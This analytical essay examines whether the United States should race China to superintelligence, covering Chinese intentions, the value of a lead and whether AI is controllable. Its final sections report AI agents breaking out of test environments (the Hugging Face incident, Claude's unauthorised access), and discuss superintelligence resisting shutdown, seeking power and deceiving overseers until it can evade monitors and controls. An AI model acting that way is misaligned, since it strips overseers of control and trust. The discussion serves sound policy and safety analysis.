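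Moonshot and DeepSeek also help other developers by publishing their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Another developer can then study or improve the model without paying to train one from scratch, so one company's advance soon benefits the others. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. American developers can use the published weights too. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models private, which would slow this sharing.

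In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and ones derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. The distinction matters for premise 1 because a company can get within a few months of the frontier by copying, without anyone in Beijing having decided to race, but it can't take the lead that way.

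### "The most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, has made the best-known case against premise 1. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argues that the race to superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage is largely American. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he writes that American companies are racing to AGI, while China's strategy prioritizes long-term development.

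Several China specialists broadly agree that China's AI developers have different priorities from American ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". Graham Webster of Stanford sees little in Chinese discussion of what he calls the "epic, messianic narrative" of American AI, in which one laboratory crosses a threshold and humanity enters a new era. Chinese scientists also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts that bigger language models will achieve it, and both he and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that true AGI needs a body. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, adds that a country with fewer advanced chips and less capital, but plenty of factories and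 industrial data, would be foolish to rely entirely on compute.

The evidence that China is racing toward the same goal comes mostly from company leaders. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said for years that AGI is the goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, told its annual conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on AI and cloud infrastructure. American companies spend much more, but Wu described the same goal that Altman and Amodei do.

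Anthropic says that Chinese military strategists hope to catch up with the United States and eventually surpass it through what they call "intelligentization", and that the People's Liberation Army has acquired DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. This is strong evidence of military rivalry but not of a race to superintelligence, since an army can use a language model to coordinate drones without wanting to build AI that is smarter than humans.

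"Fiction" therefore fits the Chinese government better than it fits the leading Chinese companies, some of which openly want AGI. The government has not organised its chips and money around that aim.

### Rivalry without a race to superintelligence

China can be a serious competitor without trying to build superintelligence. A model that is eight months behind is good enough for most customers, and in CAISI's tests DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A model that far behind may also be good enough for some attackers. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

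Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead, warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. It considers model quality the most important part of the contest, but thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. If so, that is a good reason to strengthen cyber defences and help American firms use and export AI, but not to hurry towards superintelligence, unless one also believes that China is about to get there first.

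A defender of premise 1 can reply that China's present intentions hardly matter. If American companies build AGI and Chinese ones copy it within a year, China will have AGI whether or not the State Council planned for it. Its leaders might then "wake up", as Aschenbrenner forecasts, and want more. This is the best argument for taking a future race seriously. But in this version, American progress starts the race and supplies much of what China needs to keep up.

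American talk could have a similar effect. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treated belief in a race as a separate danger from an actual race, because either could encourage developers to skimp on safety or make conflict more likely. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. Chinese officials who favour caution could then lose influence and Beijing could start to concentrate its compute, which American officials might cite as proof that they had been right.

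One remark at a conference is weak evidence that this is happening. Chinese leaders also had their own reasons to want advanced AI, and they published their 2017 plan years before the current American rhetoric. Still, the United States could have some influence on Chinese policy without controlling it.

### Chinese reactions to the slowdown debate

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while keeping the American lead. Responding on September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interests. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Beijing said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook".

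Chinese state media made the same argument at greater length. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the *Global Times*, quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that Washington's focus on containing China risked pushing safety aside. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told the paper that the United States would be unable to constrain China's progress. The article also argued that even the winner of the race could not escape the risks of AI, and cited Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in four incidents during security tests.

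That amounts to an attack on premise 3, the control assumption, in a state newspaper. The argument is also convenient for China, which is behind. None of the people quoted offered to slow Chinese development in return.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI the day before Guo spoke. According to an Associated Press summary carried by ABC News, the dangers it describes are mostly those of people misusing AI: "hostile forces" undermining China's political system, deepfakes spreading rumours, and data leaks. Chen named Claude and GPT as examples of models that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws. A security minister who sees American models as weapons has an obvious reason to want equally good Chinese ones. China's top leaders continue to call for faster development and technological self-reliance, along with control of the risks. The Chinese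 response in September is therefore little evidence of a race to superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think China would stand still while the United States moved ahead.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Americans have twice overestimated a rival in a contest over a decisive weapon. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and refugee physicists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In May 1942 James Conant, a leader of the American project, wrote that the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. But the German army had already decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and the research continued on a small scale. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. German scientists still hadn't produced one when the war in Europe ended more than two years later.

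In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

The estimates behind the "missile gap" were further off. In December 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, American intelligence projected that the Soviets could have about 100 intercontinental missiles one year after first deploying them, and 500 within two or three years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The actual number was four. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. Partly in response, the Soviet Union built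 up its own force, which had overtaken the American total by about 1970.

In both cases the Americans had good evidence that the rival could build the weapon, but they guessed at how hard it was trying. People who argue for Premise 1 risk making the same mistake. Chinese companies can clearly build models close to the frontier, but that doesn't show that the state is doing all it can to reach superintelligence.

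But these examples can't show that China isn't racing. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942, given what the scientists knew, and it would have been reckless to assume the best about Hitler. Satellites could eventually count missile launchers, but they can't show what a company is training in a data centre. The United States has also underestimated a rival's progress. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

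## What a lead in AI would be worth, and how a rival might respond

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. In that time it neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor stopped it from catching up. People who argue for racing expect a lead in AI to be worth much more than that monopoly was. This claim, premise 2, is easiest to test if we assume for now that the leader will control what it builds.

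### How a lead could turn into dominance

For Bostrom, a decisive strategic advantage means world domination, which requires much more than having the best army. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a country with a "strategic monopoly" would not. Only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's definition.

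The route to either one starts with AI research. Once an AI can do the work of a top AI researcher, its developer can run many copies of it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, the developer would get through a decade of AI development in a year. A rival that began the year a few months behind and kept working at the old pace would end it about nine years behind.

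Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the leader could then also use its AI to develop a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, better drones, sensors that reveal where submarines are hiding, and a working missile shield. They also expect economic power to shift. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's output will depend less on its population and more on how many advanced chips it has for running them.

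Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War depends on AI speeding up research in this way. If AI made military research ten times faster, a country two years ahead in AI could gain a 20-year lead in weapons, roughly the lead the coalition had over Iraq.

The first step has already begun. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the effect of AI on Anthropic's own research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. A doubling is still far short of a tenfold speedup, but METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further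 acceleration.

### What six months amounts to

METR measures AI progress by time horizon. Its researchers give an AI agent a range of tasks, mostly in software, and compare its results with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

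This gives a simple way to express a lead. If the leader is L months ahead and the horizon doubles every D months, the leader's horizon is longer than the follower's by a factor of

2^(L/D).

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead means the leader can do tasks about 3.2 times as long as the follower can, and a twelve-month lead means tasks about 10 times as long. When the leader can do 27-hour tasks, a follower six months behind can do tasks of about eight and a half hours, and one a year behind can do tasks of a little under three hours. The best Chinese models have trailed by four to nine months in 2026, which would amount to a factor of between 2.2 and 5.7.

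The factor stays the same while both sides improve at the same rate, but it grows if the leader speeds up first. Suppose the leader's pace doubles once its AI is good enough at research, and the follower's pace doubles when it reaches the same level six months later. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year, so the factor has risen from 3.2 to 10. Further speed-ups would increase it again. The possibility of such speed-ups is the best reason to think that a short lead could matter a great deal.

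None of these factors measures military power. A model with a horizon ten times as long can handle longer tasks, but that doesn't make its work ten times as valuable or the army that uses it ten times as strong. Equal multiples don't represent equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Gregory Lewis argues more generally, in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better, and that a small rise in score might bring a huge gain in real ability or almost none.

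In war, the value of a lead in AI depends on whether it makes a new attack possible, not just on the size of the lead. An AI that is ten times better at searching for submarines but still can't find them wouldn't let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear-armed submarines in a first strike. But a slightly better hacking model might find the one flaw that gets it into an enemy's network.

The trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The larger uncertainty is how well success on these tasks carries over to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with OpenAI and Google's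 published data on their internal AI use. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI reported and 41 times those Google reported. Models also do worse when answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Planning a military campaign is closer to that kind of work than to fixing software.

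### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

The comparison with the Gulf War leaves out the important fact that Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons. In his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country escape the threat of nuclear retaliation.

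To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroys the enemy's whole arsenal or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at nearly the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody could test the full operation beforehand. Greater intelligence can't make up for missing information. Even a superintelligence can't predict a general's line of attack if the general chooses it by tossing a coin in private.

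The other side would also respond, perhaps by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks more thoroughly, or keeping missile submarines in a lake such as Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled in the way drugs are.

Fearon uses North Korea as an example of what a small arsenal can do. It has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has also had little success coercing it. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, wars between major powers were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Now they are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome has an advantage. An AI boom that made the American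 economy several times larger wouldn't change that.

Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident. They think AI might be able to locate submarines and mobile launchers, or confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions. Fearon's argument is stronger in one respect, because an attacker would need to be almost certain of success, and it is hard to see how it could be. But a very sudden advance would leave the defender little time for many of his countermeasures. He also dismisses as fanciful AI that could manipulate almost anyone's mind, and he offers no view on AI systems that act for themselves.

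Fearon's argument makes a strategic monopoly look unlikely, especially after a lead of only months. It gives much less reason to rule out subnuclear dominance, since he accepts that the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent didn't consider vital.

### Theft and slow adoption

A lead must also last long enough for the leader to use it. Followers need a model's outputs to catch up through distillation, so a company can prevent this by keeping its best model private. Theft is harder to prevent. In the same collection, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage cites RAND experts who think frontier companies are years away from reliable protection against sophisticated state attackers. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

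A thief who copied a model's weights would close the gap in models immediately, but would still need chips to run them. Brundage expects other countries to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much compute they have to adapt and run the models. If he is right, America's larger supply of chips is a more durable advantage than its better models. Releasing a model a few months earlier does little to increase that supply.

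Armed forces are also slow to change. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that working out how to use a technology usually matters more than getting it first or even having the best version. The first militaries to own tanks and aircraft had to discover how to use them. Scharre sees an "adoption competition" between the United States and China more than an arms race, and notes that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He expects the most dramatic changes, such as large swarms of cooperating drones, to take decades. Fearon adds that factories, suppliers and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree would delay any new weapon.

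Aschenbrenner could answer that automated scientists and robots would shorten all of this, and they might, but a developer would have to build the robots first.

A short lead in AI would most likely bring a military advantage in cyberwarfare, because it requires no new factories and Scharre expects the fastest adoption there. A cyberattack could do enormous damage to a country's power grid or communications, but it would be less useful for conquering a nuclear power. Fearon thinks disabling a country's nuclear command systems would work only temporarily, so the attacker would also need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

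### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would do if the United States reached AGI a year or so before China. American success would prove that AGI was possible and reveal part of how to build it. China would start a crash programme, and the United States would have perhaps a year before Chinese AGIs appeared.

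Gwern lists some things the United States could do with a one-year lead over China. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share or license the technology to buy China off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very rapid economic growth before its monopoly ended. Gwern suspects that governments would choose some easier stopgap, as the United States did after 1945. Bombing Moscow at once, as the mathematician John von Neumann favoured, might in theory have kept the nuclear monopoly, but Gwern writes that it was never going to happen.

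Aschenbrenner and Amodei's answer is to build overwhelming strength and then offer China a deal. For this to work, the leader must turn better AI into military superiority before China catches up, and China must accept the deal despite having nuclear weapons. Armed forces change slowly, so a year's lead may not be enough.

A year's lead could still be useful for a less ambitious goal, such as repairing software flaws before another country's AI can exploit them. This doesn't require dominating anyone, but the benefit is much smaller than the one advocates use to justify the risks of a race.

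### The threat of sabotage

China might not let the United States have that year. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country wouldn't stand by while a rival tried to gain a strategic monopoly. Although Schmidt and Wang had both publicly called for America to win at AI, all three reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They write that China could see such a project from space and would act to stop it.

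The argument begins with how one country's project to build superintelligence would look to a rival. If the country succeeded and kept control of the system, it could do what it liked to everyone else. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either way, the rival would have reason to stop the project before it was finished.

They also think that a rival would have the means, and describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

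1. Spying on the developer, for example through its internal messages or its employees' phones.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developer might not suspect an attack.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, for instance with missiles.
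5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The developer couldn't do much to stop rivals from sabotaging its project. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Each government would therefore expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt at dominance, so it wouldn't make one.

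Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think the United States and China are already in this position. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain in advance what they would do at each stage of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let other countries inspect them. They also want governments to agree not to fortify the largest data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. Ordinary AI services would be safe from attack, and countries would go on competing over chips, drones and economic growth.

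If this scheme works, a lead is worth less than premise 2 suggests, because the leader can't safely use it to seek dominance. Pulling visibly ahead could even make its data centres a target.

### Whether the threat would work

A rival can't stop a project it doesn't know about. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that progress in AI depends on data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily assess. Large data centres are easy to see, but Brundage doubts that an observer could tell from the outside whether their chips were doing civilian or military work.

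METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the problem is hard even for outsiders the company invites in. METR's staff had privileged access, yet they found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite uncertain how to combine it. Spies might do better in one way, because they could read what the developer's leaders tell each other in private, but those leaders can be wrong about their own systems.

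Governments would also have to decide what justifies an attack. AI improves gradually, without a clear event like a missile launch to respond to. Research at Anthropic sped up to about twice its earlier pace without any obvious moment for Beijing to intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated AI research, but they don't say exactly how much automation is too much, and they count defining thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no tidy solution. A threshold set too low would make every large AI company a target, while one set too high might delay the attack until the leader was already far ahead.

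As a partial remedy, Brundage would tie threats of force to agreed safety and security standards, so that a project's owners would know which rule they had broken. But that requires the kind of international agreement that is impossible according to premise 5.

Sabotage could also achieve too little, because a developer with backups in several places could restart a ruined training run. And China may not want to attack at all. Karl Mueller, who wrote the collection's chapter on averting attacks, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let America reach AGI first, then copy the results and count on putting them to better use. They would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to damage them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. If so, the United States would have little sabotage to fear, and the deterrence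 would not be mutual.

A deeper weakness of the nuclear comparison is that MAIM requires a government to attack first, based on a guess about what a rival's computers will soon be able to do, whereas nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate. A critic of the nuclear analogy, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AGI would reward pre-emption instead of restraint. If the first country to deploy AGI wins almost permanent supremacy, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. This argument assumes that the winner takes everything. If Fearon is right, the loser keeps its nuclear weapons and can survive coming second, so its leaders have less reason to panic, though they might panic anyway if they don't believe him.

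### Preventive attack and Taiwan

Mueller thinks the risk of war depends more on leaders' beliefs than on the real state of the technology. A preventive attack aims to weaken a rival before it grows stronger. An AI race would lead to one only if leaders saw a reason to attack and decided that attacking was better than their other options. Even a false belief that a rival was about to neutralise their nuclear weapons might be enough.

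The temptation to strike a rival first has precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though neither attack happened.

Mueller, citing work by his RAND colleagues Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, notes that the country that won the race to AGI might also attack, to keep its monopoly. That would be one answer to Gwern's question, and it could start a war between nuclear powers.

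Mueller describes three ways to discourage preventive attacks. A country can protect its AI projects, but it has to pay for the protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is still exposed. It can threaten to retaliate, but a covert cyberattack may leave it unsure whom to punish. Or it can reassure its rivals, for example by being more open about its projects or sharing some of the technology. Some of this advice conflicts with MAIM. Mueller counts stronger data centres as a defence, while Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify them, because a project that nobody can sabotage would alarm everyone else.

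Taiwan adds to the danger because it is central to the production of AI chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues include chip factories among the possible targets of sabotage. A war or blockade there would disrupt the chip supply that American AI companies depend on. China would lose less if export controls had already cut it off from most of those chips. A Chinese government that thought it was about to lose a decisive race might see this imbalance as a further reason to act against the island, which it already claims.

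The war could also start over Taiwan and spread to AI. Mueller points out that either side might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce its opponent. Fearon adds that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an invasion, and that American bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. In his auction, much would depend on which side cared more about Taiwan, and a lead in AI models would not settle that.

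### The case that speed would make the world safer

Kreps argues that a faster race is not necessarily more dangerous. She thinks the danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the period before AGI, provided governments could follow what their rivals were doing. AGI might then help prevent wars by showing leaders how an opponent was likely to interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

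Her argument has some force against MAIM. A long standoff in which each side watches the other's data centres and wonders whether to attack would give both many chances to make a mistake.

But the historical comparison doesn't fit her conclusion well. The United States had the bomb throughout those years and the Soviet Union had it from 1949, so the crises in Korea and Cuba came after both countries had it. Satellite photographs, rather than speed, did much to correct the American belief in a missile gap.

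Kreps assumes that governments will be able to see benchmark results, the compute that developers use and other signs of progress. A close race gives developers reasons to hide this information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Kreps acknowledges that a country that is open about its progress may lose out to a secretive one. If speed is safe only with openness, the American government would have to let China see much of what American companies are doing, which would make the lead harder to keep.

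## The assumption that AI is a weapon its owner controls

A lead in AI is useful to the United States only if American AI does what Americans want. People who argue for racing seldom defend this assumption, and calling AI a weapon makes it easy to overlook. Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon humanity will ever have developed. Owners can control most weapons, but their control over AI depends on how much of what makes ordinary weapons controllable also applies to it.

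### What makes a gun controllable

People find guns easy to control for several reasons:

- A gun does nothing until someone fires it.
- It sends the bullet where the shooter points it.
- Its maker can test it in advance, and it works much the same way on a battlefield as on a firing range.
- Its owner can put it down.
- It has no aims, and it doesn't change itself.

Thieves steal guns, and soldiers sometimes turn theirs on their own officers. But a person always pulls the trigger, so anyone who wants to stop the shooting knows they have to stop that person.

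A guided missile gives its owner a little less control than a gun does. The crew picks a target and the missile steers itself, so a heat-seeking missile may follow the wrong source of heat. The crew can't call it back after launch, although engineers can build in a self-destruct command. Otherwise it is much like a gun. Its makers can test it on a range, and it won't redesign itself in flight.

A contagious pathogen is much harder to control. An army that releases one can choose where the first infections happen but not where later ones do, and it can't call the pathogen back. The pathogen has no aims, but it copies itself and mutates, and natural selection favours the variants that spread best, whatever the army wanted. Laboratory tests can't show how it will behave after a year of circulating among people.

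Software can escape in a similar way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes how Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student, released a self-copying program, or worm, in November 1988 to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread much faster than he intended, and within hours it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Morris briefly considered releasing a second worm to stop the first, then realised that other people would have to contain it. He lost control of the worm even though it had no intelligence and no plan.

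A present-day AI agent does nothing until someone starts it, but it may then take hundreds of steps that nobody specified. The user describes a result and the agent works out how to achieve it, which may involve actions the user would have forbidden. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". An agent has aims at least in the limited sense that it tries another way when the first one fails. Developers learn less from testing an agent than gunmakers learn from test-firing a gun, because the agent will meet situations that no tester thought of. The operator can still switch the agent off if someone notices the problem in time. The underlying model usually doesn't change while the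 agent works, though agents can write software and now help to build their successors.

A superintelligence could be harder to control than a gun. Its owners would want it to act without waiting for orders, because people would be too slow to direct it. It would choose its own methods and might design its own successors. Its owners would need to know whether it would still obey when it could get away with disobeying, but they couldn't safely test this. It might also resist being switched off, since it couldn't achieve most goals once shut down.

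An AI system's goals might be wrong for ordinary technical reasons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain in *The Manhattan Trap* that developers would have to specify what they wanted the system to pursue, and even if they did this well, it might learn something slightly different. Because power is useful for so many purposes, even a harmless-looking mistake could give the system a reason to seek power.

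None of this proves that a superintelligence would disobey. It might have exactly the aims its developers intended, and it would then be easier to use than any gun. But unlike a gun's owner, its owners would have to trust it.

*Keep The Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, compares a chainsaw, which can kill you, with a pet tiger, which might also decide to. Aguirre would let developers keep building narrow systems and passive ones that answer questions, but not superintelligence. That would mean giving up much of what the race is supposed to win. As Katzke and Futerman point out, much of a superintelligence's usefulness to an army would come from its ability to act autonomously.

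### Knives, mercenaries and wooden horses

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the same objection to world leaders at Davos in January 2026. In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that a knife's owner decides whether to cut salad or murder someone, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". He told the half-legendary story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it for themselves. Harari said leaders understand that human mercenaries may rebel, but don't consider that an AI fighting their wars could take power from them.

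The story assumes a conflict of interest between an AI and its owner. The Anglo-Saxons arrived with ambitions of their own, but an AI gets its aims from training, so it would have a reason to rebel only if its developers made a mistake. "Decide" is also a loose word, since even a guided missile decides when to turn. The important difference is how much the owner leaves open. A general who tells an AI to win a war leaves almost everything open, unlike one who tells a missile to hit a particular aircraft.

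Harari had already applied the idea to dictators in the 2024 interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, he said, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who relies on AI brings a new and much more powerful subordinate into the palace. Aschenbrenner fears the opposite, a dictator with perfectly obedient robots. If Harari is right, the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to be careful with AI.

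In a 2023 *Time* article titled "AI Is Not an Arms Race", the AI researcher Katja Grace noted that in a classic arms race, one side could at least in theory get ahead and win. With AI, she argued, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case hurrying could be the losing move. The summer before, she had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers. Nearly half thought that human-level machine intelligence, if built, would have at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

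Grace compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that the ice may break if he sprints, that another person, Bob, might sprint anyway, and that he can surely sprint more carefully than Bob.

People often reply that AI companies are clearly racing. Grace (2026) answers in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this shows what the companies are doing, not whether it is good for them, since people can compete hard at something that brings them no reward. She imagines rival cities, each dragging a huge wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so the fact that other cities are bringing them in is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest one.

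Grace doesn't claim to know what is in the horse, and if it is treasure, the first city to get one inside may win. But she argues that advocates of racing have to address what the horse contains, and can't justify racing just by pointing to the other cities.

Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns about the effects of technology, said in his April 2025 TED talk *The Narrow Path* that AI differs from nuclear weapons and aeroplanes because nobody can reliably control it (Harris, 2025). He said that its ability to reason about new situations makes it both useful and hard to control. That October he made a separate argument, telling GZERO Media (2025) that the United States "beat China to social media" and that this had made the country "radically weaker".

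Harris's social media example shows, if he is right about the harm, that a country can win a technology race, keep control of the technology and still regret the result. Facebook's engineers could have switched off its recommendation software at any time, and it did roughly what they had built it to do, which was keep people looking at the screen. The harm is disputed, though, and American companies made a great deal of money from social media. Harris concludes that countries should compete over how well they use and govern technology, which makes more sense for the commercial race than for a race to superintelligence.

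### AI as normal technology

The fullest case that AI is still a tool is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. For example, they expect trained people to remain about as good as AI at forecasting elections and at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, nobody will have to contain a vastly superior intelligence.

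Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are many ways to control AI besides the two people often picture, which are making it perfectly well-meaning and having a human approve every step. They expect that the human would come to approve steps without checking them, and they put more faith in methods engineers already use for other dangerous systems. An operator can give an AI access only to what it needs for the task, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible, or install an automatic shutoff. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can also monitor the more capable ones.

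Companies would have good reasons to use these methods, because a badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which they describe as cautious, pulled ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down. They also doubt that an AI could reach a powerful position while misunderstanding its orders. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

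An AI that behaves well only until it has enough power would pass that test. Narayanan and Kapoor know this, but they regard deception as an engineering problem because developers can inspect a model's internals and better AI will help them detect deception. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several of their claims, including that outside controls are enough without alignment. The dispute depends mostly on how capable AI will become. Outside controls work as long as the people and programs checking a system can understand what it is doing, and a system far more capable than its checkers might find ways around the controls.

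In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They still held the view that AI is a normal technology after the Hugging Face incident and others like it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) present it as a middle ground between the AI safety community, which largely saw a crisis of alignment, and the cybersecurity community.

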